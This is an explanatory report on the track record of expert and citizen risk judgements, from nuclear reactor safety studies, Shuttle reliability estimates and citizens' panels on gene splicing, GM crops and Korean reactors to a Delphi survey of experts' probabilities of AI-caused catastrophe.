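The group did not object to expert judgement in general. It pointed out that the odds at a racetrack are only opinions, yet they match the results remarkably well over time. But gamblers see the result of every race, and nobody had any experience of a reactor's pressure vessel bursting. The group wanted extra caution wherever a result depended on a judgement made without such experience.

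The reviewers disagreed about accidents that Rasmussen's team might have left out. Some thought these could multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Reactors had then run for several hundred reactor-years without a meltdown, which set an upper limit on the risk. The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could analyse such a complicated machine well enough to be confident that the risk was far below that limit. The whole group was unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study claimed.

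Defenders of the study replied that its estimate was, if anything, too high. Science Applications, a firm that had worked on the study, argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the average was most likely too high by a factor of 12. The firm also concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, so even this sympathetic review supported Lewis's main criticism. *WASH-1400* (1981), a comparison with operating experience, cites a milder conclusion from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power companies' research body, that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly understated".

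### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, six months after the Lewis report, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity got out.

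Rasmussen's team had foreseen much of this. They had found that, for the type of reactor used at Three Mile Island, small leaks from holes half an inch to two inches wide contributed more to the chance of a meltdown than large pipe breaks, and a stuck valve is in effect a small leak. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not adequately reflect the study's findings about small leaks, equipment upsets and human error. This ranking was probably the most useful result in the study, and the NRC could have acted on it without believing the figure of 1 in 20,000.

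The study was weaker on what people might do. In its analysis of large pipe breaks, the main human error was forgetting to switch the emergency cooling to a new water source. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling was working, but the operators turned it down because they thought that was correct. It is much harder to list every harmful action a confused operator might think is correct than to list the steps an operator might forget.

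The accident made the central estimate look doubtful but could not rule out the range. American plants had run for very roughly 400 reactor-years by then. At the central estimate of 1 in 20,000 a year per reactor, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2%. At 1 in 4,000, the top of the range, it was almost 10%.

### NUREG-1150

The NRC's next big attempt was NUREG-1150, a five-plant study published in 1990 as *Severe Accident Risks*. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, the study's designers developed the elicitation in response to Lewis's criticisms and to a later review of their first draft.

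The experts came from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors, and sat on seven panels of 3 to 10 people. Each panel dealt with questions that were important to the risk and had no widely accepted answer, such as how far the pressure in the containment building would rise when molten fuel broke through the reactor vessel. The experts could add or drop questions. Specialists in decision analysis warned them about overconfidence and had them practise on questions with known answers. The experts then prepared their own analyses, discussed them and gave probability distributions. Analysts wrote up each expert's answers and reasons. The NRC had the experts check these summaries, then published them alongside the combined result.

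A reader could now see what each expert believed and why, which had been almost impossible in 1975. The analysts also carried the experts' uncertainty through the calculation. A computer repeatedly drew a value from each distribution and ran the accident model with those values, producing a range of risks. The schedule left no time to do the same for the spread of radiation and its effects on health. The analysts used the practice questions only for training and weighted the experts equally whatever their calibration, so nobody knows whether the warnings about overconfidence worked.

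The NRC also advised caution about any estimated risk at or below one in 10 million per reactor-year, because events the analysts had not studied might matter more. By that standard, the 1975 estimate of a one-in-a-billion accident deserved very little trust.

One of the five plants was Surry in Virginia, which Rasmussen's team had also analysed. Faults inside the plant gave a core-damage frequency of 4.1 in 100,000 reactor-years, close to the old average of 5. Fires added about another 1.1. The 1975 study had treated earthquakes as negligible, which its reviewers doubted. On one set of estimates, earthquakes added 19, more than four times the figure for internal faults.

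### Two answers about earthquakes

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) each asked experts to estimate how often strong shaking would hit reactor sites in the eastern United States, where large earthquakes are rare and the records are short. Livermore questioned experts individually, while EPRI used six teams that shared data and worked through it together.

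At many sites, Livermore's average estimate of earthquake hazard was several times EPRI's, though the medians were much closer. A good part of the gap came from one of Livermore's five experts on ground motion, whose model predicted far stronger shaking than the others' and pulled up the average, like the eleventh expert in the example of risks A and B. For Surry, EPRI's figures put earthquakes behind internal faults as a risk, so the plant's most urgent problem depended on which panel's estimates were used.

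Power companies paid for EPRI's study, which produced lower estimates than Livermore's, so there was good reason to check it. When Livermore went back to its experts in the early 1990s with better procedures, its own estimates fell towards EPRI's, mostly supporting the industry's study.

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) under Robert Budnitz, who had served on Lewis's panel. In 1997 it reported that the two studies had differed more because of their procedures than because of the science. Under its guidelines, experts are supposed to evaluate every credible model rather than defend their own. The resulting distribution should cover the views of the informed technical community, including reasonable minority views. In the most elaborate version, a facilitator questions the experts, makes sure they are answering the same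 question, and may give less weight to an expert who can't support an extreme view. Outside reviewers follow the work from the start.

This prevents one person's unexamined model from deciding the result, but it also gives the facilitator a lot of power. An accurate summary of a community's beliefs will also include any mistake its members share. Cooke's seed questions could in principle expose such a mistake, but very few can be written about earthquakes that strike once in 10,000 years.

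### The record after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The tsunami that followed was about 14 metres high, and the plant's owner had prepared for one of less than 6 metres. The water disabled most of the backup power, and three reactors melted down.

Loss of all power was a well-known path to a meltdown, and Rasmussen's team had analysed it 36 years earlier. The plant's defences did not allow for a single event that cut both mains and backup power at several reactors at once. Engineers at the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of over 15 metres could reach the site, but managers asked for more study and built no new defences.

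By then the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. The table gives the chance of at least as many meltdowns as occurred, first at Rasmussen's central estimate, then at the top of his range.

| What one counts | Number | Chance at 1 in 20,000 | Chance at 1 in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, leaving out Chernobyl | 2 | 17% | 88% |
| All three accidents | 3 | 4% | 70% |
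| Reactors that melted | 5 | 0.1% | 30% |

The argument is mostly about which row to use. Counting each reactor treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent events, though one tsunami caused them all. Leaving out Chernobyl is reasonable when testing a study of American designs, since the Soviet reactor worked differently and had no comparable containment building. A strict test would also leave out the years that such reactors ran. Some analysts instead add smaller accidents in which fuel melted, such as those at Saint-Laurent in France. The United States alone has had one meltdown in more than 4,500 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one meltdown in that period was about one in five.

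Safety has also changed. Regulators and companies altered plants and training after Three Mile Island, so an average over five decades doesn't measure today's risk. Rasmussen's team had expected improvement, and warned that applying its results to more than 100 reactors, or for more than about five years, would exaggerate the danger. The worldwide accident record suggests that the team instead underestimated the danger, but it fits the top of the team's range, 1 in 4,000, quite well.

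### Managers and engineers at NASA

The Space Shuttle is a cleaner test because everyone agrees on what counts as losing one. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of Challenger, which killed its crew of seven in January 1986. In an appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

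NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 39%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. Two losses are too few to determine the true risk precisely, but the managers' estimate is far outside the range that fits them reasonably well, which is about 1 in 20 to 1 in 550.

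The simplest estimate came from past flights of solid-fuel rockets. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets, and that special care could bring it slightly below 1 in 100. Since each Shuttle had two such boosters, even the lower rate implied a risk of about 1 in 50 per flight. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. They argued that with people aboard, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

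Managers also treated the shuttle's survival on earlier flights as evidence of safety. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints, the type of seal that later failed on Challenger. The erosion once reached a third of a ring's radius. Because a ring in a test had failed only when cut three times as deep, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion showed that something was wrong.

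Feynman suggested that managers may have exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability to keep government funding, or may have sincerely believed their number because they talked so little with their own engineers. Technical knowledge did not fully protect engineers from overconfidence either. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100, but engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000. Companies that assess the dangers of their own AI models have a similar interest in low estimates.

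A structured elicitation would at least have put these numbers side by side before the launch, with a reason for each, and a decision-maker who saw a thousandfold disagreement would have had to ask about it. Elicitation might not have prevented the loss of Columbia, however. Feynman had examined the boosters, the main engines and the electronics, and noted that nobody had studied the orbiter or the external fuel tank in the same way. Columbia broke up on its return because foam from that tank had punched a hole in its wing during launch.

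## Lay deliberation on gene splicing, GM crops and nuclear power

Most of the people who estimated the risks of reactors and the Space Shuttle built those machines, ran them or regulated them. Since the 1970s, governments have also asked ordinary citizens to study a disputed technology and say what to do about it. Citizens' panels rarely state probabilities, so nobody can score them the way one can score Rasmussen's estimate of a meltdown. But one can still check what members learned, whether they noticed things experts had missed, and how sensible their advice looks decades later.

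### How the formats work

| Format | People | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 12 to 15 | Two weekends of preparation, then three or four days | A report that the panel writes |
| Citizens' jury | 12 to 24 | Three to five days | A verdict with reasons |
| Deliberative poll | 100 to 500 | Usually one weekend | Private answers to the same questions, before and after |
| Citizens' assembly | 50 to 160 | Several weekends over some months | Votes on recommendations |

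The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, developed the consensus conference for citizens. According to the encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences*, the Board first appointed an oversight committee of experts and interested parties. It then prepared background material on the technology and its likely social and ethical effects, and recruited 12 to 15 citizens, who received a stipend. The panel spent two weekends reading, deciding what to ask and helping to choose the experts. At the conference, which was open to the public, the experts spoke and the citizens questioned them. The panel then withdrew to write its report, sometimes working through the night. Experts could correct factual errors before publication but could not change the conclusions.

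A citizens' jury works more like a court. Witnesses argue for different positions, the jurors question them, and a moderator keeps time and makes sure quiet members get to speak. The jurors then discuss the evidence among themselves and give a verdict.

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think if it were better informed. Organisers survey a random sample, invite its members to a weekend of moderated small-group discussions and question sessions with experts, and then repeat the survey. Participants don't have to agree on a text, and each gives a final answer in private, as in the last round of a Delphi study.

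Citizens' assemblies are larger than juries and last longer. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 citizens and a judge as chair, and spent five weekends on abortion alone before voting by secret ballot.

Organisers of all four formats usually invite people by lottery, but most of those invited decline. Balancing the volunteers by age, sex and region can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as willingness to spend weekends discussing public policy. Organisers can at least ask volunteers for their views on the subject and balance the panel on those too.

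### Where organisers can steer the result

The sponsor usually chooses the question, and this is probably the easiest way to steer a panel's conclusions. A panel asked under what conditions farmers should grow a GM crop will find it awkward to answer that they should not grow it at all.

Choosing experts fairly is hard. Suppose 95 of 100 specialists think a technology is safe. If each side gets equal time, the panel may think the specialists are evenly split. If the sides get time in proportion to their numbers, the minority gets three minutes in an hour, which is too little for the panel to test its argument properly. Facilitators can also cut a discussion short, and whoever drafts the report can soften a minority's objection.

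The usual remedies are to put people from both sides on the oversight committee, publish the briefing material, let the panel call its own witnesses and have members vote privately. These work fairly well against a biased briefing but do much less to correct how the question is framed, because the sponsor has normally set the question before anyone else is involved. Expert elicitation has the same weakness. Saeri and colleagues' experts rated risks on a scale with no column for harm to AI systems, and a citizens' panel would have had just as much trouble with that scale.

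### The Danish Board of Technology

Denmark made lay deliberation a regular part of national politics before any other country. The Danish Board of Technology began in 1986 as a temporary body, and parliament made it permanent in 1995. Its first consensus conference, in 1987, covered gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament afterwards decided not to fund work on genetically engineered animals in a research programme. The Board had held more than 20 such conferences by 2011, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation.

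Other countries copied the format. In 1994 the Science Museum organised the first British version, in which 16 lay people questioned experts on plant biotechnology (*Lay panel to witnesses academic witnesses*, Times Higher Education, 1994). The panel gave the technology qualified support. Although the Danish model was often admired, Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, noted that researchers had asked few empirical questions about it.

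In November 2011 the Swedish association Vetenskap & Allmänhet reported that the Danish Board of Technology might close (*Danish Board of Technology threatened with closure*, 2011). The Board lost its state funding, and in June 2012 its staff and work moved to a private non-profit foundation funded by commissions. EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment bodies, reports in its *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* that Danish politics had split into two blocs that talked to each other less, and that parliament's demand for hearings had fallen sharply over five years. The foundation expected a turnover of only about 9 million kroner (€1.2 million) a year.

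Members of parliament generally thought well of the Board's work, according to the same profile, but that did not save it. Politicians who already know how they will vote have little use for independent advice from citizens or experts. The US Congress had closed its expert-run Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

### Asilomar: scientists set the terms

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, allows the closest comparison of experts and citizens, because both judged the same hazard within two years of each other. A biologist cuts a gene out of one organism and inserts it into another, often the bacterium *E. coli*. Some biologists worried that a laboratory strain carrying a gene from a tumour virus could escape and infect people, since *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul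 Berg of Stanford University in 1971 to object to an experiment of this kind that Berg's laboratory was planning. Berg dropped it. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. Everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume gene-splicing experiments, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists present. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) report in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the participants agreed most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk. Minimal-risk work would need little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while high-risk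 work would need air locks, showers, treated waste and bacteria that could grow only in the laboratory. They also agreed that scientists should not yet attempt a few experiments, such as cloning genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

The organisers acknowledged that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and called for regular reassessment.

The experts at the Asilomar conference reached agreement face to face, without a structured elicitation or written probabilities. Asilomar is therefore better evidence about experts deciding together than about Delphi studies or Cooke's weights. The experts also had something to lose. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg's later explanation that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

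The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, turned the Asilomar terms into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of laboratory, from P1, an ordinary one, to P4, the type used for biological warfare research. The lawyer Richard Berger described them as rules "devised by scientists for scientists" in *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge* (1978). They bound only people with NIH grants, and the only penalty was losing the grant. They also assumed that DNA from species closer to humans was more dangerous. Berger pointed out that this assumption had no experimental support and overlooked harm to crops and livestock.

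### The Cambridge board: citizens review the terms

Harvard University was meanwhile planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. After a local newspaper put the story on its cover, Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings. In July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as described in Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

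James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the members himself and explained his choice in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutrals because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because disagreement among scientists about the danger was the only reason the city had the problem, and a knowledgeable scientist without a settled view would be hard to find.

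Nine people agreed to serve. They included a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a former councillor, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, and Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar at Tufts University. The city's health commissioner chaired the board at first but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, leaving four men and four women to vote. No member did genetic research. This was lay deliberation but not a mini-public, because the members weren't chosen by lottery. Eight randomly chosen residents would almost certainly have had less medical and technical training.

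The board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants, see the laboratory plans, and request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The members met twice a week for four months and ran themselves like a jury, according to Cambridge Day (2026). They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 more, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts. They agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions:

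- All P3 experiments had to use a strain of bacteria in the EK2 class, which scientists had weakened so that almost none could survive outside the laboratory.
- Institutions had to write a safety manual and train everyone who worked in the laboratory.
- They had to check that their bacterial strains were pure, and test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They had to try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in laboratory workers, for example in the gut, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
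- Each institution's safety committee had to include a technician and a community member from outside the institution.
- A new city committee would review every project and inspect laboratories.

In February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, then adopted the board's recommendations 9–0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) also banned any work that needed more than P3 containment with EK2 bacteria, and set a fine of $200 a day. The board had wanted the federal government to extend the guidelines to private companies and keep a register of laboratory workers, so that researchers could look for diseases that take years to appear. Krimsky thought the guidelines had concentrated on short-term infection and neglected harm that develops slowly.

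Scientists on both sides praised the board. In Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, George Wald, a biologist who opposed the research, admired the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, had one reservation, that the rules for P3 laboratories would have been strict enough for P4. Daniel Hayes, the board's chair, replied that the NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the weakened bacteria were an easy extra precaution.

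Cambridge's restrictions on gene splicing burdened some scientists. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) describes a letter in which the Nobel laureate David Baltimore complained that the city forbade work he wanted to do at MIT, even though the NIH rules allowed it. The city's new health commissioner replied that if safe enough organisms did not exist, scientists had a reason to create them.

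Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, thought the board had been too timid because it had not asked who would profit from genetic engineering or what alternatives people were ignoring. They also doubted that other cities could count on a city manager to pick such an independent group. The first complaint is about the board's charge, which confined it to public health. The board's members noted this limit in their report and added that decisions about risk should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

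### How the feared hazard turned out

The feared harm from gene splicing never appeared. Berg (1995) reported that scientists had done "literally millions of experiments" in 20 years with no documented hazard to public health, and ten years later the count was in the hundreds of millions. If 100 million experiments produced no accident, the average accident rate is very probably below about 3 in 100 million, because a rate that high would have had a 95% chance of causing at least one. But this average covers mostly harmless experiments, and scientists waited until the rules changed to do the ones deferred at Asilomar.

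Both groups therefore overestimated the danger, and the scientists who had said there was none were right. The citizens were a little further off, because they started from the experts' rules and added to them. That doesn't make either decision a mistake, because in 1975 nobody had measured how long laboratory bacteria survived outside, and finding out was worth a few months' delay. The Economist's *One city's concern* puts the delay in Cambridge at about seven months. The delay had very little effect on Harvard because its new laboratory was not ready.

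The scientists at Asilomar were experts in splicing genes, but the question was whether a spliced bacterium could start an epidemic. Many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training in handling germs, according to Fredrickson. Berg and colleagues admitted that the people who made the new molecules did not usually study bacterial infection. When specialists in infectious disease looked at the problem, they agreed almost unanimously that the standard laboratory strain could not colonise a human gut or become dangerous because of a bit of foreign DNA. An organiser choosing experts on AI risk could easily repeat this error, because people who train models do not necessarily know much about pathogens or power grids.

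The citizens' best contribution was to notice weak arguments. Krimsky recalled that many assurances of safety rested on analogy, evolutionary theory and "extravagant extrapolations from a narrow data base". The assurances turned out to be correct, but at the time nobody had shown that they were. The board also saw that rules for grant-holders would not cover industry, which later did most of the gene-splicing work.

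Both groups concentrated on accidents. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked in the field at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that people "completely ignored" deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. Citizens who get their list of dangers from experts can miss the same dangers the experts missed.

Cambridge now has 130 biotechnology companies with permits, although many biologists had feared that local rules would drive research away. Scheffler argues that the rules helped, because companies preferred a settled system to a fight in a town without one. Biogen, the first of these companies to choose Cambridge, negotiated with the city to revive the 1977 ordinance after officials had accidentally repealed it. Another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up on neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, after 200 residents turned up to question it. The rules clearly did not put companies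 off, but they were probably not the main attraction, since both companies also badly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT.

### GM Nation

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. According to Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, it promised to consider lay views alongside expert advice. It sponsored a national debate called GM Nation? to collect those views. The official aim, quoted in Gaskell's *Science policy and society* (2004), was to learn what people thought "particularly at the grass roots level".

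Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form, and 36,557 forms came back. Of those who replied, 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain and only 2% would accept them whatever the circumstances, according to *Most Britons oppose GM crops* by GMWatch, which campaigns against them.

These figures describe the people who chose to reply. If 40% of the public opposed GM crops and each opponent were four times as likely as anyone else to send in a form, opponents would make up 73% of the forms, whether 300 arrived or 300,000.

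The organisers had foreseen this problem and recruited ten discussion groups, leaving out people who already knew a lot about GM crops or were involved in the controversy. The Open University explains that each group met twice, at the beginning and end of the debate, so that the organisers could compare them with the people who had volunteered. As the recruited members learned more, they became more worried about the risks but also more willing to see possible benefits. The organisers concluded that no silent majority held very different views.

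Tom Horlick-Jones's team of independent evaluators spent 12 months behind the scenes and concluded that the debate had exaggerated the strength of anti-GM feeling, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). In the team's own survey, the public was wary and undecided rather than firmly opposed. 85% agreed that not enough was known about the long-term health effects of GM food. But 45% thought GM crops could benefit consumers in future and 56% thought they could help developing countries, according to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*.

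A parliamentary committee was harsher in *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), calling the exercise "an opportunity missed" and blaming the government for providing too little money and setting an "absurdly tight deadline". The scientific review, the economic review and the results of the farm trials all came out too late to inform the debate. In 2004 the government announced that it would judge each crop separately, and approved one GM maize with conditions. The manufacturer then abandoned the crop as uneconomic, so no British farmer grew it.

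GM Nation was mostly a public consultation, with the weakness that all consultations have, though people often cite it as a failure of lay deliberation. Only its ten small groups did anything like deliberating, and they met just twice.

### The Shin-Gori reactors

South Korea avoided most of these mistakes in 2017. President Moon Jae-in had promised to stop building two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, which were nearly 30% complete and had already cost about 1.6 trillion won. After taking office, he paused construction and left the decision to a citizens' panel. A committee under a former Supreme Court judge ran the panel in three months, much like a deliberative poll.

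The committee surveyed 20,006 people and drew 500 from the roughly 6,000 who were willing to take part, balancing the group by age, sex and opinion on the reactors. The participants studied briefing material and online lectures for a month, then met for three days in October. Of the 500, 471 stayed to the end. Both sides of the reactor debate helped write the material, and both at times threatened to walk out over the rules.

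| When | Finish the reactors | Stop | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Start of the final meeting | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| End of the final meeting | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| Final choice, with no undecided option | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

Opinion moved most among people in their twenties, whose support for finishing the reactors rose from less than a fifth to more than half. Panel members' scores on eight factual questions about nuclear power also rose, from about three correct answers to six.

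Among people who already had an opinion in the first survey, 57% wanted to finish the reactors, very close to the final 59.5%. A critic could say that the government's three-month process only confirmed a poll, although more than a third of the public had no opinion at the start and nobody could have known which way they would go. The panel's reasons were also useful. On a separate question, 53% wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power in future, and only 10% wanted it to rely more. Many members evidently thought it was wasteful to abandon two half-built reactors and unwise to start more.

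Moon accepted the result within days. Construction resumed, against his election promise, but he kept his policy of building no further reactors. Supporters of nuclear power complained that the committee had exceeded its remit by asking about long-term policy. The decision to resume building the two reactors lasted, but the next president, Yoon Suk-yeol, reversed Moon's policy against further reactors after 2022.

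### Learning and polarisation

Nearly all of these panels judged one technology at a time, so they are better evidence of whether citizens can understand a risk than of whether they can rank twenty risks. There is good evidence that citizens can understand a risk, since participants in deliberative polls usually answer more factual questions correctly afterwards. Their opinions also often change a lot. When eight Texas electricity companies held such polls between 1996 and 1998, the average share of customers willing to pay more for renewable power rose from 52% to 84%.

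Participants can learn the briefing material without learning the truth, since a slanted briefing would also raise test scores. A before-and-after comparison also doesn't show what caused a change in opinion, because outside events affect opinion too. A control group helps separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of those events. In America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of about 500 voters, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the issues that had divided them most. A comparison group that did not deliberate changed much less.

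More worryingly, discussion may make people more extreme. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie tested this in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) with ten small groups in Colorado, five from liberal Boulder and five from conservative Colorado Springs. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. Disagreement within the groups also shrank.

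But those groups consisted of like-minded people, with no briefing, no experts and no moderator. Organisers of deliberative polls mix people at random and provide all three. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked at 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 such polls and found no routine or strong tendency for groups to become more extreme, more uniform or closer to the views of their better-off members. Fishkin was one of the researchers and had an obvious interest in the result, though the sample is large. The two studies are compatible, since discussion can polarise people but mixed groups with a moderator mostly prevent it.

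### Whether parallel panels agree

There is little reason to follow a panel's decision if a second panel would have decided the opposite. An ideal test of this would put the same question to several randomly chosen panels run by different organisers, but almost nobody has funded one.

In 2009 the Danish Board of Technology coordinated World Wide Views on Global Warming, in which about 4,000 citizens in 38 countries discussed the same questions on the same day. Around nine in ten wanted an urgent climate deal. But they had all read the same briefing, so some of the consensus may have come from how it was written.

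GM food is a better case because many countries held panels independently. Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues compared them in *Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics* (2009) and found that citizens almost always recommended more caution than their governments favoured. So panels seem to agree on a general direction, but that is less helpful when a decision is close. Two panels of 15, drawn from a public split 55 to 45, would have a good chance of reaching different majorities through sampling error alone. The Korean panel, with 471 members and a gap of 19 points, was much less vulnerable to this error.

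The Cambridge board also shows that a cautious panel can still approve research. Its members heard months of frightening testimony and let the work go ahead.

### Effect on policy

The OECD found in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) that authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in about three-quarters of the 55 cases for which it had data. This probably overstates how often authorities follow a panel's advice, because officials who ignored a panel have little reason to record what happened to its recommendations. Many of the cases were also local, and a council can carry out a recommendation such as building a cycle path on its own.

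National governments are less reliable. President Emmanuel Macron promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of the 149 proposals. In 2021 the convention's 150 members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Ireland's assembly had more influence because a referendum followed. In the assembly, 64% voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least early in pregnancy, and 66% of voters then chose to remove the constitutional ban. The two votes were on slightly different questions, but they suggest that a panel can learn a great deal and still hold views close to the public's.

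Whether someone has to act on the answer seems to matter most. Cambridge's council had a moratorium about to expire, and Moon had a half-finished building site and had publicly promised to accept the verdict. The British government had promised only to take the public's views into account, and the Danish parliament had not promised even that.

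## Expert estimates of AI catastrophe

AI specialists have written down many probabilities of catastrophe since 2022, whereas the scientists at Asilomar never wrote down any. Some of the specialists' figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Part of that gap is real disagreement about AI, but much of the rest depends on how the organisers defined catastrophe, whom they asked and how they combined the answers.

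### A Delphi study of 24 risks

The fullest comparison of AI risks is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. They ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels. Someone who thought AI-enabled weapons would probably kill dozens of people but might kill millions could put 70 points on "substantial", 20 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic".

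If governments and companies carried on as they were, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe (over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm) within five years. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
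| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing each other and releasing unsafe systems. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to attack others, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what a model can do, whether through misuse, accident or the model's own aims. The last two categories overlap, since an AI helping someone make a bioweapon would fall under both.

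The intervals show roughly how much the average might change with a different panel of similar people. They don't account for mistakes about AI that such people might share.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability of a catastrophe, and adding up the estimates for each risk would not give it. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. But if the same disaster would count under several headings, the total could be little more than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. The researchers warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

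The experts thought "pragmatic" mitigation would help with every risk, lowering mean severity by 0.36 to 0.53 points, but five risks still had an estimated chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The largest falls were in risks that started high, which may mean that those risks are easier to reduce or only that they had further to fall. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half. The scenario may partly explain this, because it assumes that organisations make an effort to mitigate risks, and a race is dangerous largely because it discourages that effort.

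### How the choice of index changes the order

Experts rated competitive dynamics slightly more severe on average than power centralization (3.49 versus 3.47) but gave it a lower chance of catastrophe (16.6% versus 18.0%). The intervals overlap so much that neither ranking is secure, and a government that used these figures to decide which to fund first would be responding mostly to noise.

Other risks shift more in the rankings. Experts gave AI misalignment, where a system pursues goals that conflict with people's, about a 17% chance of causing catastrophe, well above their estimate for false information. But false information ranked in the top five by mean severity, and misalignment did not. With mitigation, environmental harm ties with dangerous capabilities at 12%, and competitive dynamics is no longer among the leading risks.

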